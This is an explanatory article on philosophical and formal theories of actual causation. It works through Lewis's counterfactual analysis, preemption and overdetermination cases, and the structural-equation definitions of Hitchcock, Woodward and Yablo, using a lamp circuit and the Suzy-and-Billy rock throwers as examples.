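# Actual causation: how the main definitions work and how they compare

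## What does it mean to say that one particular event caused another?

Actual causation, also called "token causation" or "singular causation", is the relation between two particular events when one brought about the other. Philosophers call the claim that the eruption of Mount Vesuvius in 79 AD caused the burial of Pompeii in ash a token claim, because it concerns particular events. They call "Erupting volcanoes cause ash clouds to form" a type claim, because it concerns volcanoes in general and would be just as true if Vesuvius had not erupted that year. Both examples are from the first part of McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics*.

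The modern attempt to define actual causation starts with a 1973 paper by the philosopher David Lewis, who used counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. From about 2000, the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern and the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward worked on definitions in a formal framework of variables and equations, which many later definitions also use. These definitions have a good deal in common. Much of the difference between them is in which of the variables' actual values a test for causation must keep and which it may change.

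*Pearl on Actual Causation* (Hitchcock, 2021) describes some features of actual causation that help us recognise it before we define it. It is a relation between particular events, and it depends on what actually happened. Even if Suzy throws a stone and a window breaks, her throw didn't cause the break if she missed or if Billy threw the stone that broke it. People usually make such causal claims after the fact, when they know more than they could have predicted. The claims also bear on moral responsibility and legal liability. For example, Suzy's parents pay for the window because her throw broke it.

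Token claims, which are about particular events, do not simply follow from type claims, which are about kinds of events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes someone who reaches for a cigarette, knocks over an ink bottle and stains the carpet. The reaching caused the stain, yet reaching for cigarettes does not cause stains in general. A type claim can also be true without any matching token claim. Drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, although nobody has ever drunk one, so the type claim cannot be a summary of particular deaths. Philosophers still disagree about which kind of claim is more basic, or whether either is.

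Courts need to establish token causation, that is, what caused a particular event. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) take from the legal literature a case of two fires advancing on a house. Fire A arrives first and burns the house down; fire B would certainly have destroyed it a little later. Many juries would name fire A as the cause, but they could not reach that verdict from the general truth that fires burn houses, since it applies equally to both fires. In *Three Concepts of Causation*, Hitchcock (2007) quotes the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, who assigned this sort of inquiry to "the lawyer, the historian, and the plain man". Scientists also need it when they explain a single episode or diagnose a single failure, because an explanation of what happened has to include what actually caused it. But Hitchcock argues that knowledge of the general causal structure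 is enough for forecasting and for deciding what to do.

### A lamp, a switch and a power supply

Take a lamp that is on if and only if its switch is on and the power is on. A causal model of the lamp begins with variables, each of which stands for something that could have gone more than one way:

- S = 1 if the switch is on, 0 if it is off
- P = 1 if the power is on, 0 if it is off
- L = 1 if the lamp is on, 0 if it is dark

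A variable needs at least two possible values, and in any situation it takes exactly one of them. Two is often enough, but not always. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) works with a gas grill whose knob has four settings, from 0 for off to 3 for high. (Which variables a model ought to contain is a hard question with a literature of its own.)

Some variables get their values from outside the model. These are the exogenous variables, here S and P: the model contains nothing about why someone flipped the switch or why the power failed. L is endogenous, because other variables in the model settle its value. They do so through a structural equation:

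L = min(S, P)

The lamp takes the smaller of the two values, so it is on only when both are 1. Unlike in school algebra, the right-hand side of the equation determines the left, never the reverse. Halpern and Pearl compare the equals sign to an assignment statement in a programming language, and some writers use ":=" to make the direction clear.

In general, a model consists of a set U of exogenous variables, a set V of endogenous variables, a function R that gives each variable its range of possible values, and a function F_X for each endogenous variable X. F_X takes the values of all the other variables and returns a value of X. We assume that anything outside the model, such as whether the bulb works, has whatever value makes the equations correct.

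A context is a setting of the exogenous variables. Suppose the switch is off and the power is on, so the context is S = 0, P = 1. Then L = min(0, 1) = 0 and the lamp is dark. The actual values are the solution to the equations in the context that really obtained. Larger models take several steps to solve, but there is always a unique solution if the model is acyclic, meaning that its variables can be listed in an order where each equation uses only variables earlier in the list. One starts with the context and works down the list, and each function returns exactly one value. A model with a loop may not have a unique solution. For example, if Y = X + Z and X = Y − Z, setting Z to 10 does not determine X and Y, since any values with Y = X + 10 satisfy both equations. Nearly all work on actual causation assumes acyclic models. Halpern and Pearl think this is a minor restriction, because one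 can usually remove a loop by attaching times to the events.

A model also has a graph, with an arrow from X to Y whenever X appears in the equation for Y. The lamp's graph has the arrows S → L and P → L. The graph contains less information than the equations. For example, a lamp that needed only one of two supplies, with L = max(S, P), would have the same arrows.

The definitions are written differently in Pearl's own format, where, as Hitchcock explains, exogenous variables represent background factors rather than events in the example. S and P would therefore both be endogenous, and each would depend on a background variable through an equation such as S = U_S. The shorter format uses "S = 0" and "P = 1" as the equations instead, and gives the same results for the lamp.

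### Changing one thing

The lamp is off, with S = 0 and P = 1. To test the counterfactual "if the switch had been on, the lamp would have been on", one intervenes on S by replacing the equation S = 0 with S = 1, leaving every other equation alone, and solving again. This gives L = min(1, 1) = 1, so the counterfactual is true in this context. Halpern and Pearl write it as [S ← 1](L = 1).

The same procedure works on endogenous variables, where it shows why the direction of the equations matters. Suppose the switch and the power are both on, so the lamp is on. Intervening to set L to 0, as if someone had unscrewed the bulb, replaces the equation for L with "L = 0". S and P stay at 1 because no equation makes them depend on L. So it is true that the lamp would have been dark if the switch had been off, but false that the switch would have been off if the lamp had been dark. Philosophers say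 that such counterfactuals do not backtrack. Lewis pictured the change as a small miracle that makes the supposition true and leaves the past as it was. Woodward thinks of it as a causal process that operates independently of the other variables in the model, as when a coin flip in a randomised trial decides who gets the drug, regardless of income or education.

This assumes that one can disrupt each equation without disturbing the rest, a property called modularity. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has criticised the requirement, and Woodward and Daniel Hausman have defended it. It seems reasonable for the lamp, since unscrewing a bulb doesn't affect the power station.

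As Hitchcock points out, intervening to give a variable the value it already has changes no values in the model. It does change some counterfactuals, however. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's gas grill example, the gas level is 3, so the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. If the gas level had been 2, the flame would have been 2 and the meat medium. But if an intervention holds the flame at 3, the meat comes out well done even when the gas level is set to 2, because the flame no longer depends on the gas. Several definitions of actual causation rely on holding variables at their actual values in this way, to block one variable's influence on another without changing the facts of the case.

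### The same equations with different causes

Go back to the dark lamp, with S = 0 and P = 1. Setting S to 1 turns the lamp on. Setting P to 0 leaves it dark. It is the switch that explains the dark. Now suppose that the switch is on and the power is off, S = 1 and P = 0. The lamp is just as dark, but this time setting P to 1 turns it on, and changing S does nothing. The power explains the dark. Here are all four contexts:

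| Actual context | Lamp | After changing S alone | After changing P alone | The lamp's state depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0, P = 1 | dark | on | dark | the switch |
| S = 1, P = 0 | dark | dark | on | the power |
| S = 1, P = 1 | on | dark | dark | the switch and the power |
| S = 0, P = 0 | dark | dark | dark | neither alone |

Every row has the same equation, L = min(S, P), and the same graph. Only the actual values differ, and the answer changes with them, so no one could identify the cause of the darkness from the wiring diagram alone.

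The reason is that an arrow from S to L marks S as a parent of L. As McDonald defines it, S is a parent of L if there is some setting of the other variables at which changing S changes L. For the lamp, P = 1 is such a setting, so the arrow is there whether or not the power was actually on last night. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, makes the point with an equation of the same form, Z = min(X, Y). The direct line from X to Z is active if Y is actually 1 and inactive if Y is actually 0.

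The generality of models does not explain this, because the variables here can stand for one lamp on one evening. In *Three Concepts of Causation*, Hitchcock models a single poisoning, including all the relevant counterfactuals, and observes that one still cannot tell from the model that the poisoner caused the death. A definition of actual causation has to supply a rule that identifies the causes from the equations and the actual values. The table uses the simplest such rule, the "but-for" test of the common law, under which a cause is something without which the effect would not have occurred. The last row of the table already seems to be a problem for this test.

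### What the equations stand for

So far L = min(S, P) has been a device for calculating. What in the world makes it correct?

Halpern and Pearl take each equation to represent a distinct mechanism, or law, that outside action could modify without altering the others. In the lamp example, the mechanism is the circuit. The counterfactuals follow from the circuit, just as a law of physics has consequences for cases that never arose.

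Hitchcock and Woodward start from the counterfactuals. For Hitchcock, a structural equation encodes a set of counterfactuals and is correct if they are true. In *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, Hitchcock (2007) counts them for a poisoning case, one for each combination of values on the right-hand side of the equation. The lamp's equation likewise encodes four counterfactuals. The lamp would be on if the switch and power were both on, and off in the other three cases. On this reading, the truth of "if the switch had been on, the lamp would have been on" is part of what makes the equation correct. On the mechanism reading, the conditional is true because the equation is correct.

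The camps are less distinct than this suggests. In the second part of *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, McDonald groups Pearl with those who take equations to represent laws, but notes that Pearl also describes a law's empirical content as a set of counterfactual relationships, so his place depends on how he connects laws and counterfactuals. Other philosophers treat the equations as representing causal influence and do not analyse it further.

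The choice matters most to anyone who hopes to explain causation in non-causal terms. If non-causal facts settle which counterfactuals are true, as Lewis believed, then a counterfactual definition of actual causation reduces it to non-causal facts. Hitchcock claims a reduction only on that condition. Woodward does not attempt one, since on his account an intervention is itself a kind of cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a technical difficulty for the counterfactual reading. Modularity requires an equation to keep holding after an intervention elsewhere, which takes nested counterfactuals ("if P were set to 1, then if S were set to 0 the lamp would be dark"). On many theories of counterfactuals, these do not follow from the plain ones. None of this changes a verdict about the lamp, and people on both sides argue over the same definitions and cases, apparently without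 needing to settle the metaphysics.

### Is the method circular?

An obvious objection is that the model already contains causal information, so anyone who uses it to define causation seems to have assumed what they set out to explain.

Halpern and Pearl reply, "Our reasoning is not circular." They aim to use general causal knowledge to answer questions about the causes of specific events, not to reduce causation to something non-causal. We know before any particular fire that lightning and arsonists can start forest fires. To determine whether arson caused the fire of June 10, 2000, we also need facts about that fire.

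The lamp example supports them. Someone who knows the wiring perfectly, but not the positions of the switch and the power, cannot say why the lamp is dark. The first two rows of the table have the same wiring but opposite answers, so the input did not already contain the answer. Hitchcock defends his own project similarly, arguing that even if counterfactual dependence turns out to be a causal notion, it differs from token causation because in some cases only one of them is present. An account of one in terms of the other therefore need not be trivial.

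Halpern and Pearl's wording needs amending, though. They describe the step as one from general knowledge to particular causes, but a model may describe a single lamp on a single evening and contain no generalisation. The definition avoids circularity because influence among variables (whether the lamp is on depends on the switch and the power) is different from causation between events (the switch's being off caused this darkness). That defence holds for single-case models too. It does not explain what influence itself consists in, and Halpern and Pearl do not claim that it does.

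### Where actual values can enter

A definition of this kind can use actual values in several ways. It can require that the cause and the effect occurred. If the switch was on, for example, "the switch was off" is not a candidate cause. It can hold other variables at their actual values while changing the candidate cause, such as holding P at 1 while changing S. If it lets some variables take non-actual values, it can require that the variables along the route (the path of arrows from cause to effect) keep their actual values, or return to them when the cause is restored.

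## Why is "without the cause, no effect" not enough?

On the but-for test, an event c is a cause of an event e if both occurred and e would not have occurred without c. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) quotes David Hume's eighteenth-century version: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed." Few philosophers after Hume took up the idea, because most thought counterfactuals were too obscure to explain anything else.

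Lewis therefore started with the counterfactuals. He used possible worlds, complete ways things could have been, and ordered them by how closely they resemble the actual world. Leaving aside impossible suppositions, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but not C. He could then say that e causally depends on c when both events occurred and e would not have occurred without c. The two events must also be distinct. You could not have said "Hello" loudly without saying "Hello", but saying it did not cause you to say it loudly.

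The results of this test depend on which counterfactuals are true. Suppose that a fall in air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and then brings a storm. The reading doesn't cause the storm, but it would be a cause under this test if a higher reading would have meant higher pressure, and so no storm. Lewis rejects the step back from the reading to the pressure. On his account, if the reading had been higher, the barometer would have been wrong, because a fault in a small, delicate instrument is less of a departure from actuality than different weather. Requiring causes to come before their effects would not solve the problem, since the reading does come before the storm.

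Philosophers dispute whether closeness between worlds rules out such backtracking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reports Adam Elga's argument that one small miracle just after an event can give a world where the event didn't happen but later history matches ours perfectly. Such a world would be as close to ours as one that keeps the past and changes the future. Causal models don't need a measure of closeness here, because interventions never backtrack.

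### A shot with a backup

The but-for test fails when something else would have caused the effect anyway. In a story usually called Backup, Trainee and Supervisor both intend to kill Victim. Trainee shoots, and Victim dies. If Trainee had not fired, Supervisor would have, and Victim would still have died. So the death does not depend on Trainee's shot, although almost everyone would call the shot a cause of it.

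Lewis had seen the problem in 1973 and never identified causation with dependence. On his theory, dependence is enough for causation but is not required. What is required is a causal chain, a finite sequence of actual events that starts with c and ends with e, in which each event after c depends on the one before it. The encyclopedia works through the solution for two assassins, and it carries over to Backup if we take Trainee's bullet in mid-flight as the intermediate event:

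1. The bullet's flight depends on Trainee's shot. If Trainee had not fired, that bullet would not have been in the air.
2. Victim's death depends on the bullet's flight. By the time the bullet is in the air, Supervisor has already held back. Remove the bullet, keep the past as it was, and nobody kills Victim.

That makes a chain from the shot to the death. No similar chain starts from Supervisor's readiness to shoot.

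Step 2 depends on the ban on backtracking. Without it, one could object that if the bullet had not been in the air, Trainee would not have fired, and Supervisor would have fired instead. Lewis replies that Trainee would still have fired, but the shot would somehow have failed to put the bullet there. The intermediate event must also come at the right time. The first twitch of Trainee's finger is too early, because Supervisor could still have stepped in, and Victim's collapse is too late, because it would have happened whoever had fired.

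The solution treats any chain of dependences as causation, which makes causation transitive, meaning that a cause of a cause of e is always a cause of e. But there are well-known apparent counterexamples to transitivity.

### Two rocks and one bottle

In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's rock flies through where the bottle had been. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so the shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's throw.

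The method that worked for Backup fails here. Suzy's rock in mid-flight depends on her throw, but the shattering does not depend on the rock in mid-flight. If her rock were removed halfway to the bottle, or a centimetre from the glass, Billy's rock would still shatter the bottle. In Backup, Supervisor had dropped out before Victim died, but Billy's rock can still shatter the bottle until Suzy's rock does. So no event between Suzy's throw and the shattering is late enough to complete a chain of dependence.

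Lewis (1986), in *Postscripts to "Causation"*, named the two kinds of case early and late preemption. In early preemption, something cuts off the backup process before the effect occurs, while in late preemption only the effect cuts it off. The two fires that Halpern and Pearl took from the legal literature are a case of late preemption, because fire B could still burn down the house until fire A does.

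If both fires had reached the house together, and each had been enough to destroy it, neither would have stopped the other from doing so. This is called symmetric overdetermination. Lewis's example is a firing squad whose eight members shoot at once. The dark lamp with both its switch and its power off has the same structure.

| | Backup | Suzy and Billy | Firing squad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of case | early preemption | late preemption | symmetric overdetermination |
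| What cuts off the alternative | an event before the effect | the effect itself | nothing |
| Does the effect depend on the candidate cause? | no | no | no |
| Is there a chain of dependences? | yes | no | only if some intermediate event needed all the shots |
| Usual verdict | Trainee's shot is a cause | Suzy's throw is a cause, Billy's is not | no firm agreement |

In 1973 Lewis set the symmetric cases aside in a footnote because he had no firm opinions about them, leaving them to be decided by whichever theory did best on the clear cases. By 1986 he thought he had been too quick. Martin Bunzl had pointed out that such cases often turn out to include an intermediate event that needed both causes. Suppose a neuron fires vigorously when two others stimulate it and feebly when only one does. If the vigorous firing counts as a different event from a feeble one, it depends on each of the two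 stimulating neurons and links both to whatever it sets off. Lewis noted that even where no such event exists, the effect still depends on the redundant causes taken together, as the prisoner would have lived if nobody in the squad had fired.

In late preemption, by contrast, people are sure that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter and Billy's didn't, but Lewis's 1973 theory doesn't count Suzy's throw as a cause. Lewis tried to repair the theory for the rest of his career.

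### Would it have been the same shattering?

One reply is that Billy's rock would have caused a different shattering, slightly later and with the glass scattering differently. If so, the shattering that actually happened depends on Suzy's throw, and the but-for test correctly counts her throw as a cause. This reply treats the effect as fragile, Lewis's word for an event that could not have occurred at a different time or in a different manner.

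Lewis considered this and rejected it because it produces far too many causes. Suppose Boddie eats a big dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. The full stomach slows the poison and slightly changes when and how he dies. If his death is a fragile event, it would not have occurred without the dinner, so the dinner is one of its causes. The problem is worse in the firing squad case. Suppose a ninth soldier was too gentle to shoot. If seven bullets instead of eight would have made it a different death, so would nine. His not shooting would then be as much a cause of the death as any of the shots.

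One could treat the effect as very fragile when testing Suzy's throw and as sturdier when testing Boddie's dinner. But this requires a rule for when to switch, a project Lewis called "not so much unfinished as unbegun." Without a rule, it's hard to see what would guide the choice except already knowing which events are the causes.

### Taking Billy out of the picture

In 1986, Lewis cautiously preferred a repair that leaves the effect alone and changes the surroundings. If Suzy threw in exactly the same way, under the same laws of nature, but with Billy nowhere near, the shattering would depend on her throw. The process from her hand to the broken glass is the same in both cases, so it seems odd for it to be causal in only one of them because of a second rock that never touched anything.

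Lewis called the relation in the original case quasi-dependence. The last event in a process quasi-depends on the first if, in most processes with the same intrinsic character, under the same laws but in varied surroundings, the last event does depend on the first. He then let causal chains include links of both dependence and quasi-dependence. Suzy's throw therefore counts as a cause, and so does each shot of the firing squad, since each would have been needed if the others had not been fired.

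Quasi-dependence assumes that whether a process is causal depends only on the process itself and the laws. In *Causation as Influence* (2000), Lewis gave up this assumption and called quasi-dependence "a bad idea". He changed his mind because of trumping cases, in which the backup process may run all the way to the effect and still not be a cause. For example, a sergeant and a major shout the same order, and the soldiers obey only the major. The sergeant's order would pass the quasi-dependence test even though it didn't cause the soldiers to act.

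### Causation as influence

In his last theory, Lewis returns to the idea that Suzy made a difference to when and how the bottle broke, but he does not claim that a later shattering would have been a different event. L. A. Paul had proposed that e depends on c if, without c, e would either not have occurred or have occurred later. This test counts Suzy's throw as a cause but not Billy's. But some causes delay their effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the metaphysics of causation describes Quentin, whose chemotherapy weakens his immune system so that he dies of pneumonia in February. Without the chemotherapy, cancer would have killed him in January. The chemotherapy postponed his death but still looks like one of its causes. Both Paul and Lewis preferred to count any difference in when the effect occurs, and Lewis also counted differences in how it occurs.

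He also varied the cause. Asking what would have happened without Suzy's throw is less clear than it sounds, since the smallest change that removes that very throw might put an almost identical one in its place. Lewis therefore considers a range of alterations. Jovanovic (2025), in *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation*, explains an alteration as an extremely fragile version of an event, with its time and manner fully specified. (Lewis also allows similar events that one might count as different ones.)

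In this definition, c influences e if altering c in a substantial range of ways, none too distant from what actually happened, would not always have led to the same alteration of e. And c causes e if a chain of influence runs from c to e.

If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock or aimed at the bottle's neck, the bottle would have broken differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference to how the bottle broke.

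Lewis himself concedes the "almost". Billy's rock exerts a tiny gravitational pull on Suzy's, and so does a distant planet, so both have some influence on the shattering. He answers that we may ignore negligible differences, just as we call a box empty when there is dust in it. But if the two throws are nearly identical and nearly simultaneous, removing Suzy's may also make only a minute difference. Lewis then says that Suzy's throw has far more influence than Billy's, and that we talk as if this difference in degree were all-or-nothing.

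Billy's influence isn't always minute, though. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if he had thrown early enough to beat Suzy, the bottle would have broken sooner and in a different way. Lewis has to count that alteration as too distant to matter. Yet he takes a similar change in the timing of Suzy's throw to show that she was the cause, and he gives no measure of distance that would distinguish the two alterations.

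Many events that nobody would call causes also have a lot of influence. In Jonathan Bennett's example, December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain affects when, where and how fast the forest burns, but Bennett holds that common sense would call it a cause of the delay and not of the fire. Boddie's dinner also counts as a cause of his death again, since it changes when and how he dies. Lewis can accept these as causes that we seldom have reason to mention, but he had himself used the dinner to argue against fragile events. Influence seems to be a good measure of how sensitive one event is to another, but not of whether one caused the other.

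### Keeping the simple test

A minority of philosophers think the search for repairs was a mistake. The dissertation *Preemption and the Counterfactual Analysis of Causation* (1999) called the debate about these repairs premature. In *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, Northcott (2021) argues that causation simply is counterfactual dependence and that we misjudge cases like Suzy's.

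The evidence comes from experiments in an unpublished 2011 manuscript by Northcott. Samples of about 40 people read short stories and rated, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), whether an event was a cause or, in some stories, whether it enabled or prevented something. In each story, a backup would have brought about the same result.

| What happened | The backup | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
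| A meteorite shatters a window | a second meteorite just behind it | 2.24 |
| A hotel guest returns a drink coupon, and a new guest uses it | a stack of spare coupons | 5.59 |
| A fielder catches a ball flying towards the moon | gravity | 5.80 |
| A small country strikes first and a war begins | a larger country's planned invasion | 5.02 |
| Thunder ends a football match that the leader then wins | the leader's next goal | 4.62 |

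People called the meteorite a cause but tended to deny causation in the other four stories, although Northcott takes all five to have the same structure. If so, no theory based on structure alone can fit every judgement, and some judgements must be rejected. Northcott would reject the one about the meteorite. Overdetermination is rare, so we have a habit of picking out whatever would normally have produced the effect. The habit weakens when a story makes it obvious that the effect would have happened anyway, as with the ball and the moon. Northcott adds that controlled experiments, like most methods of causal inference in medicine and the social sciences, test for what makes a difference.

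The ratings don't show which judgements are the illusions. Northcott acknowledges that they would fit equally well if people were wrong about the coupon and right about the meteorite, so the case for the simple test rests mainly on scientific practice. The test also has a consequence that is hard to accept. Either meteorite would have broken the window without the other, so on the simple test neither was a cause of its breaking.

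Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* keeps the simple test as an account of one kind of causation, dependence. It distinguishes this from production, in which one event brings about another. On this view, Suzy's throw produced the shattering even though the shattering did not depend on it.

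## What does holding other variables at their actual values achieve?

In Backup, Victim's death does not depend on Trainee's shot, because Supervisor would have fired if Trainee had not. But Supervisor did not actually fire, and if we hold that fact fixed, the death does depend on Trainee's shot, because Victim would have lived if neither of them had fired.

Hitchcock calls this an explicitly nonforetracking counterfactual. Foretracking means supposing a change and letting its effects follow. When we suppose that Trainee did not shoot, we normally let Supervisor's behaviour change too, since it depends on Trainee's. The counterfactual about Victim prevents this by including in its "if" clause the condition that Supervisor's behaviour stays the same.

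Lewis accepted that such counterfactuals make sense, but he did not use them to define causation. In his definition, each "if" clause supposes something about a single event. Hitchcock argues that this leaves some influences undetected. If X influences Z both directly and through Y, then to detect the direct influence one has to change X, keep Y as it was, and see whether Z changes, which means supposing two things at once. With one supposition at a time, the only way to separate the two influences is to find another event along the direct path and test each link for dependence, as Lewis did with the bullet in flight.

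The supposition about Supervisor would work just as well if the guns killed at a distance, with nothing travelling from gun to victim. Hitchcock also thinks it is a better explanation of why the case is so easy to judge, since only a trained philosopher would think to suppose that the bullet vanishes halfway to its target.

### Active routes

Hitchcock turns the idea into a definition for causal models. A route from X to Z is a sequence of variables that starts with X and ends with Z, in which each variable is a parent of the next. A variable other than X and Z is intermediate between them if it lies on some route from X to Z. To find out whether a particular route is active:

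1. Find every variable that is intermediate between X and Z but does not lie on this route.
2. Intervene to hold each of these variables at its actual value.
3. Change X and solve.
4. The route is active if some change to X changes Z.

If every intermediate variable lies on the route, there is nothing to hold fixed, and the test is for ordinary counterfactual dependence. An event c is a cause of e if they are distinct events that both occurred and at least one active route connects the variables that represent them in an appropriate model, even if other routes are inactive. Which models are appropriate is a separate question.

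For Backup, let T be 1 if Trainee shoots, S be 1 if Supervisor shoots and V be 1 if Victim dies. "Not" swaps 0 and 1, and "or" gives 1 when at least one of the two values is 1:

- T = 1
- S = not T
- V = T or S

The solution is T = 1, S = 0, V = 1. If we set T to 0 and hold nothing fixed, S becomes 1 and V stays at 1, so the but-for test fails. T has two routes to V, one direct and one through S. To test the direct route, we hold S at its actual value by replacing "S = not T" with "S = 0". Setting T to 0 then gives V = (0 or 0) = 0. The direct route is therefore active, so Trainee's shot caused the death.

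The route through S is inactive. The direct arrow from T to V has no variable on it to hold fixed, so when we set T to 0, S becomes 1 and Victim still dies.

The but-for test fails in Backup because changing T affects V along both routes, and the two effects cancel. Holding S fixed stops the change from passing through Supervisor, so any change in V must come from Trainee's own shot.

It matters that we hold S at its actual value, 0, because Supervisor did not fire and so contributed nothing. If we held S at 1, Supervisor would fire, and Victim would die whatever Trainee did.

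As Hitchcock points out, we can tell that S should be held fixed without first knowing that Trainee's shot caused Supervisor to hold back. The definition requires only that S be on a route from T to V, and the equations show that it is.

### Suzy and Billy again

The same method works for late preemption, where Lewis's chains of dependence failed. Halpern and Pearl's equations for the rock throwers have variables for the two throws (ST and BT), for whether each rock hits the bottle (SH and BH), and for whether the bottle shatters (BS). Both throws are 1, and the other equations are:

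- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit. So SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. There are three routes to test:

| Candidate cause | Route | Held at its actual value | Result of setting the throw to 0 | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | ST → SH → BS | BH = 0 | SH = 0, BS = 0 | yes |
| Suzy's throw | ST → SH → BH → BS | nothing | SH = 0, BH = 1, BS = 1 | no |
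| Billy's throw | BT → BH → BS | nothing | SH = 1, BH = 0, BS = 1 | no |

The first row means that if Suzy had not thrown, and Billy's rock had still not hit the bottle, the bottle would have survived. Unlike Lewis's theory of influence, this reasoning does not rely on small differences in how the bottle broke.

Billy's throw can affect the shattering only through BH, so we may not hold BH fixed. His throw doesn't affect SH, because Suzy's rock hits whether or not he throws. Holding more variables at their actual values would not make his throw a cause, because SH is actually 1, and that alone is enough to shatter the bottle.

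Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, object that the supposition in the first row seems causally impossible: Suzy doesn't throw, and Billy throws accurately, but his rock doesn't hit the bottle. One answer is that an intervention on BH overrides its usual equation, as if a bystander had caught the rock just before it landed.

This makes the supposition intelligible, but it doesn't fully answer Andreas and Günther. Hitchcock refuses to take seriously a similar supposition about a hiker who ducks a boulder, in which the boulder reaches the hiker's head without having fallen. Andreas and Günther ask why this is any more far-fetched than Billy's rock failing to arrive. The definition of an active route doesn't explain the difference, so the explanation has to come from the conditions on appropriate models.

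### Woodward's definition

Woodward gives a similar definition, called AC, in the book *Making Things Happen* (2003). Van der Galiën (2018), in *Making Things Happen*, a thesis named after the book, sets out its two clauses:

- AC1: X actually has the value x, and Y actually has the value y.
- AC2: On at least one route from X to Y, an intervention on X changes Y when the other direct causes of Y, those not on this route, are fixed at their actual values.

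If both hold, X = x is an actual cause of Y = y. A direct cause of Y is a parent of Y in the graph. Woodward adds that direct causes of Y on no route from X to Y are assumed to keep their actual values too. In an acyclic model this happens automatically, because any direct cause of Y that changing X could change is on a route from X to Y.

Van der Galiën illustrates AC with a traveller crossing a desert. One enemy poisons the water in the traveller's canteen with cyanide. Another makes a hole in the canteen, the water drains out, and the traveller dies of thirst. Let P stand for the poisoning, H for the hole, C for swallowing cyanide, D for dehydration and M for death. P and H are both 1, and:

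- C = P and not H
- D = H
- M = C or D

To test the hole along H → D → M, we hold C at its actual value, 0. Setting H to 0 then gives D = 0 and M = 0, so the hole caused the death. (If we let C vary, the traveller would drink the poison from the mended canteen and still die.) To test the poisoning along P → C → M, we hold D at its actual value, 1. Setting P to 0 leaves M at 1, so the poisoning did not cause the death.

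Woodward's and Hitchcock's definitions agree about Backup, the rock throwers and the traveller. But Hitchcock holds fixed every intermediate variable off the route, while Woodward holds fixed only those that are direct causes of the effect. This makes a difference when a variable off the route influences the effect only through a variable on the route.

We can construct such a case by adding a newspaper to Backup. The paper reports the death if and only if Victim dies, so the new equation is N = V. Did Trainee's shot cause the report? Take the route T → V → N:

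- On Hitchcock's definition, S is intermediate between T and N and off the route, so it stays at 0. Setting T to 0 gives V = 0 and N = 0. The route is active, and the shot caused the report.
- On Woodward's, the only direct cause of N is V, which is on the route. There is nothing to hold fixed. Setting T to 0 gives S = 1, V = 1 and N = 1, so the report does not depend on the shot. The other route, through S, gives the same result.

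Taken literally, AC implies that the shot caused the death and the death caused the report, but the shot did not cause the report. If we remove V from the model and write N = T or S, S becomes a direct cause of N. We then hold S at 0, and AC implies that the shot did cause the report. It is hard to see why including the death in the model should change the result, so Hitchcock's choice of variables seems better here.

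### Holding facts fixed without equations

Yablo's *De Facto Dependence* (2002) develops a similar idea without structural equations. An effect de facto depends on a cause if it depends on that cause when we hold the right facts fixed. For Suzy's throw, the right fact is that Billy's rock never touches the window (this version has a window instead of a bottle). In *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation*, Yablo describes this as what would have happened "given how things actually went down".

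Yablo explains why the but-for test goes wrong. Billy's miss did not help to break the window, but it is part of why the window needed Suzy's rock to break. Without her throw, Billy's rock would not have missed, so the test removes the cause together with one of the reasons it was a cause.

Because the facts held fixed can be of any kind, the idea also applies where there is no process to interrupt. In Jonathan Schaffer's example, a law of magic makes the first spell of the day take effect at midnight. Merlin casts a spell at noon to turn a prince into a frog, and Morgana casts the same spell at six. Merlin's spell causes the transformation, although Morgana's would have caused it if Merlin had not cast his, and no events come between a spell and its effect. Yablo holds fixed that nobody except Merlin casts a first spell. Any other spell would have been the first if Merlin had not cast his,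 so there would have been no spell at all and the prince would not have become a frog.

But if any fact can be held fixed, everything causes everything. If a dog barked while the window was breaking, then it is a fact that either the dog barked or the window did not break. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the bark, it follows that the window did not break, so the window's breaking depends on the bark. Yablo wants to exclude such contrived facts in favour of natural ones.

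Holding natural facts fixed can mislead too. In an example from Hartry Field, Billy plants a bomb under Suzy's chair. She notices it and gets away before it explodes, and a few hours later a doctor finds her in good health. If we hold fixed that the chair exploded, then had Billy not planted the bomb, she would have had no warning and would have been hurt. The doctor's finding therefore depends on his planting the bomb, which surely did not cause it.

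Yablo's solution is to compare what the effect needed with what it would have needed without the candidate cause. If Billy had not planted the bomb, the doctor's report would still have depended on various later events, such as the doctor's alarm clock going off. It depends on all of those with the bomb too, so the bomb is just one more need, which Yablo calls artificial. The need for Suzy's throw is not artificial. Without her throw, the breaking would have needed Billy's throw and the flight of his rock. Her throw either meets those needs or removes them. On the final definition, c causes e if some fact that makes e depend on c is more natural than any fact that shows the need for c to be artificial.

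The main difficulty is that Yablo does not explain what makes one fact more natural than another, as he says in a footnote. Andreas and Günther show why this matters using the fact that Suzy's rock is never far ahead of Billy's, which is true and not obviously contrived. If we hold this fact fixed and suppose that Billy had not thrown, Suzy's rock would have had to stay close to the one in Billy's hand, so it would not have reached the window. Billy's throw then looks like a cause of the breaking. Only a more natural fact showing that the breaking's need for Billy's throw is artificial would rule this out, and Andreas and Günther find it hard to see what that fact could be.

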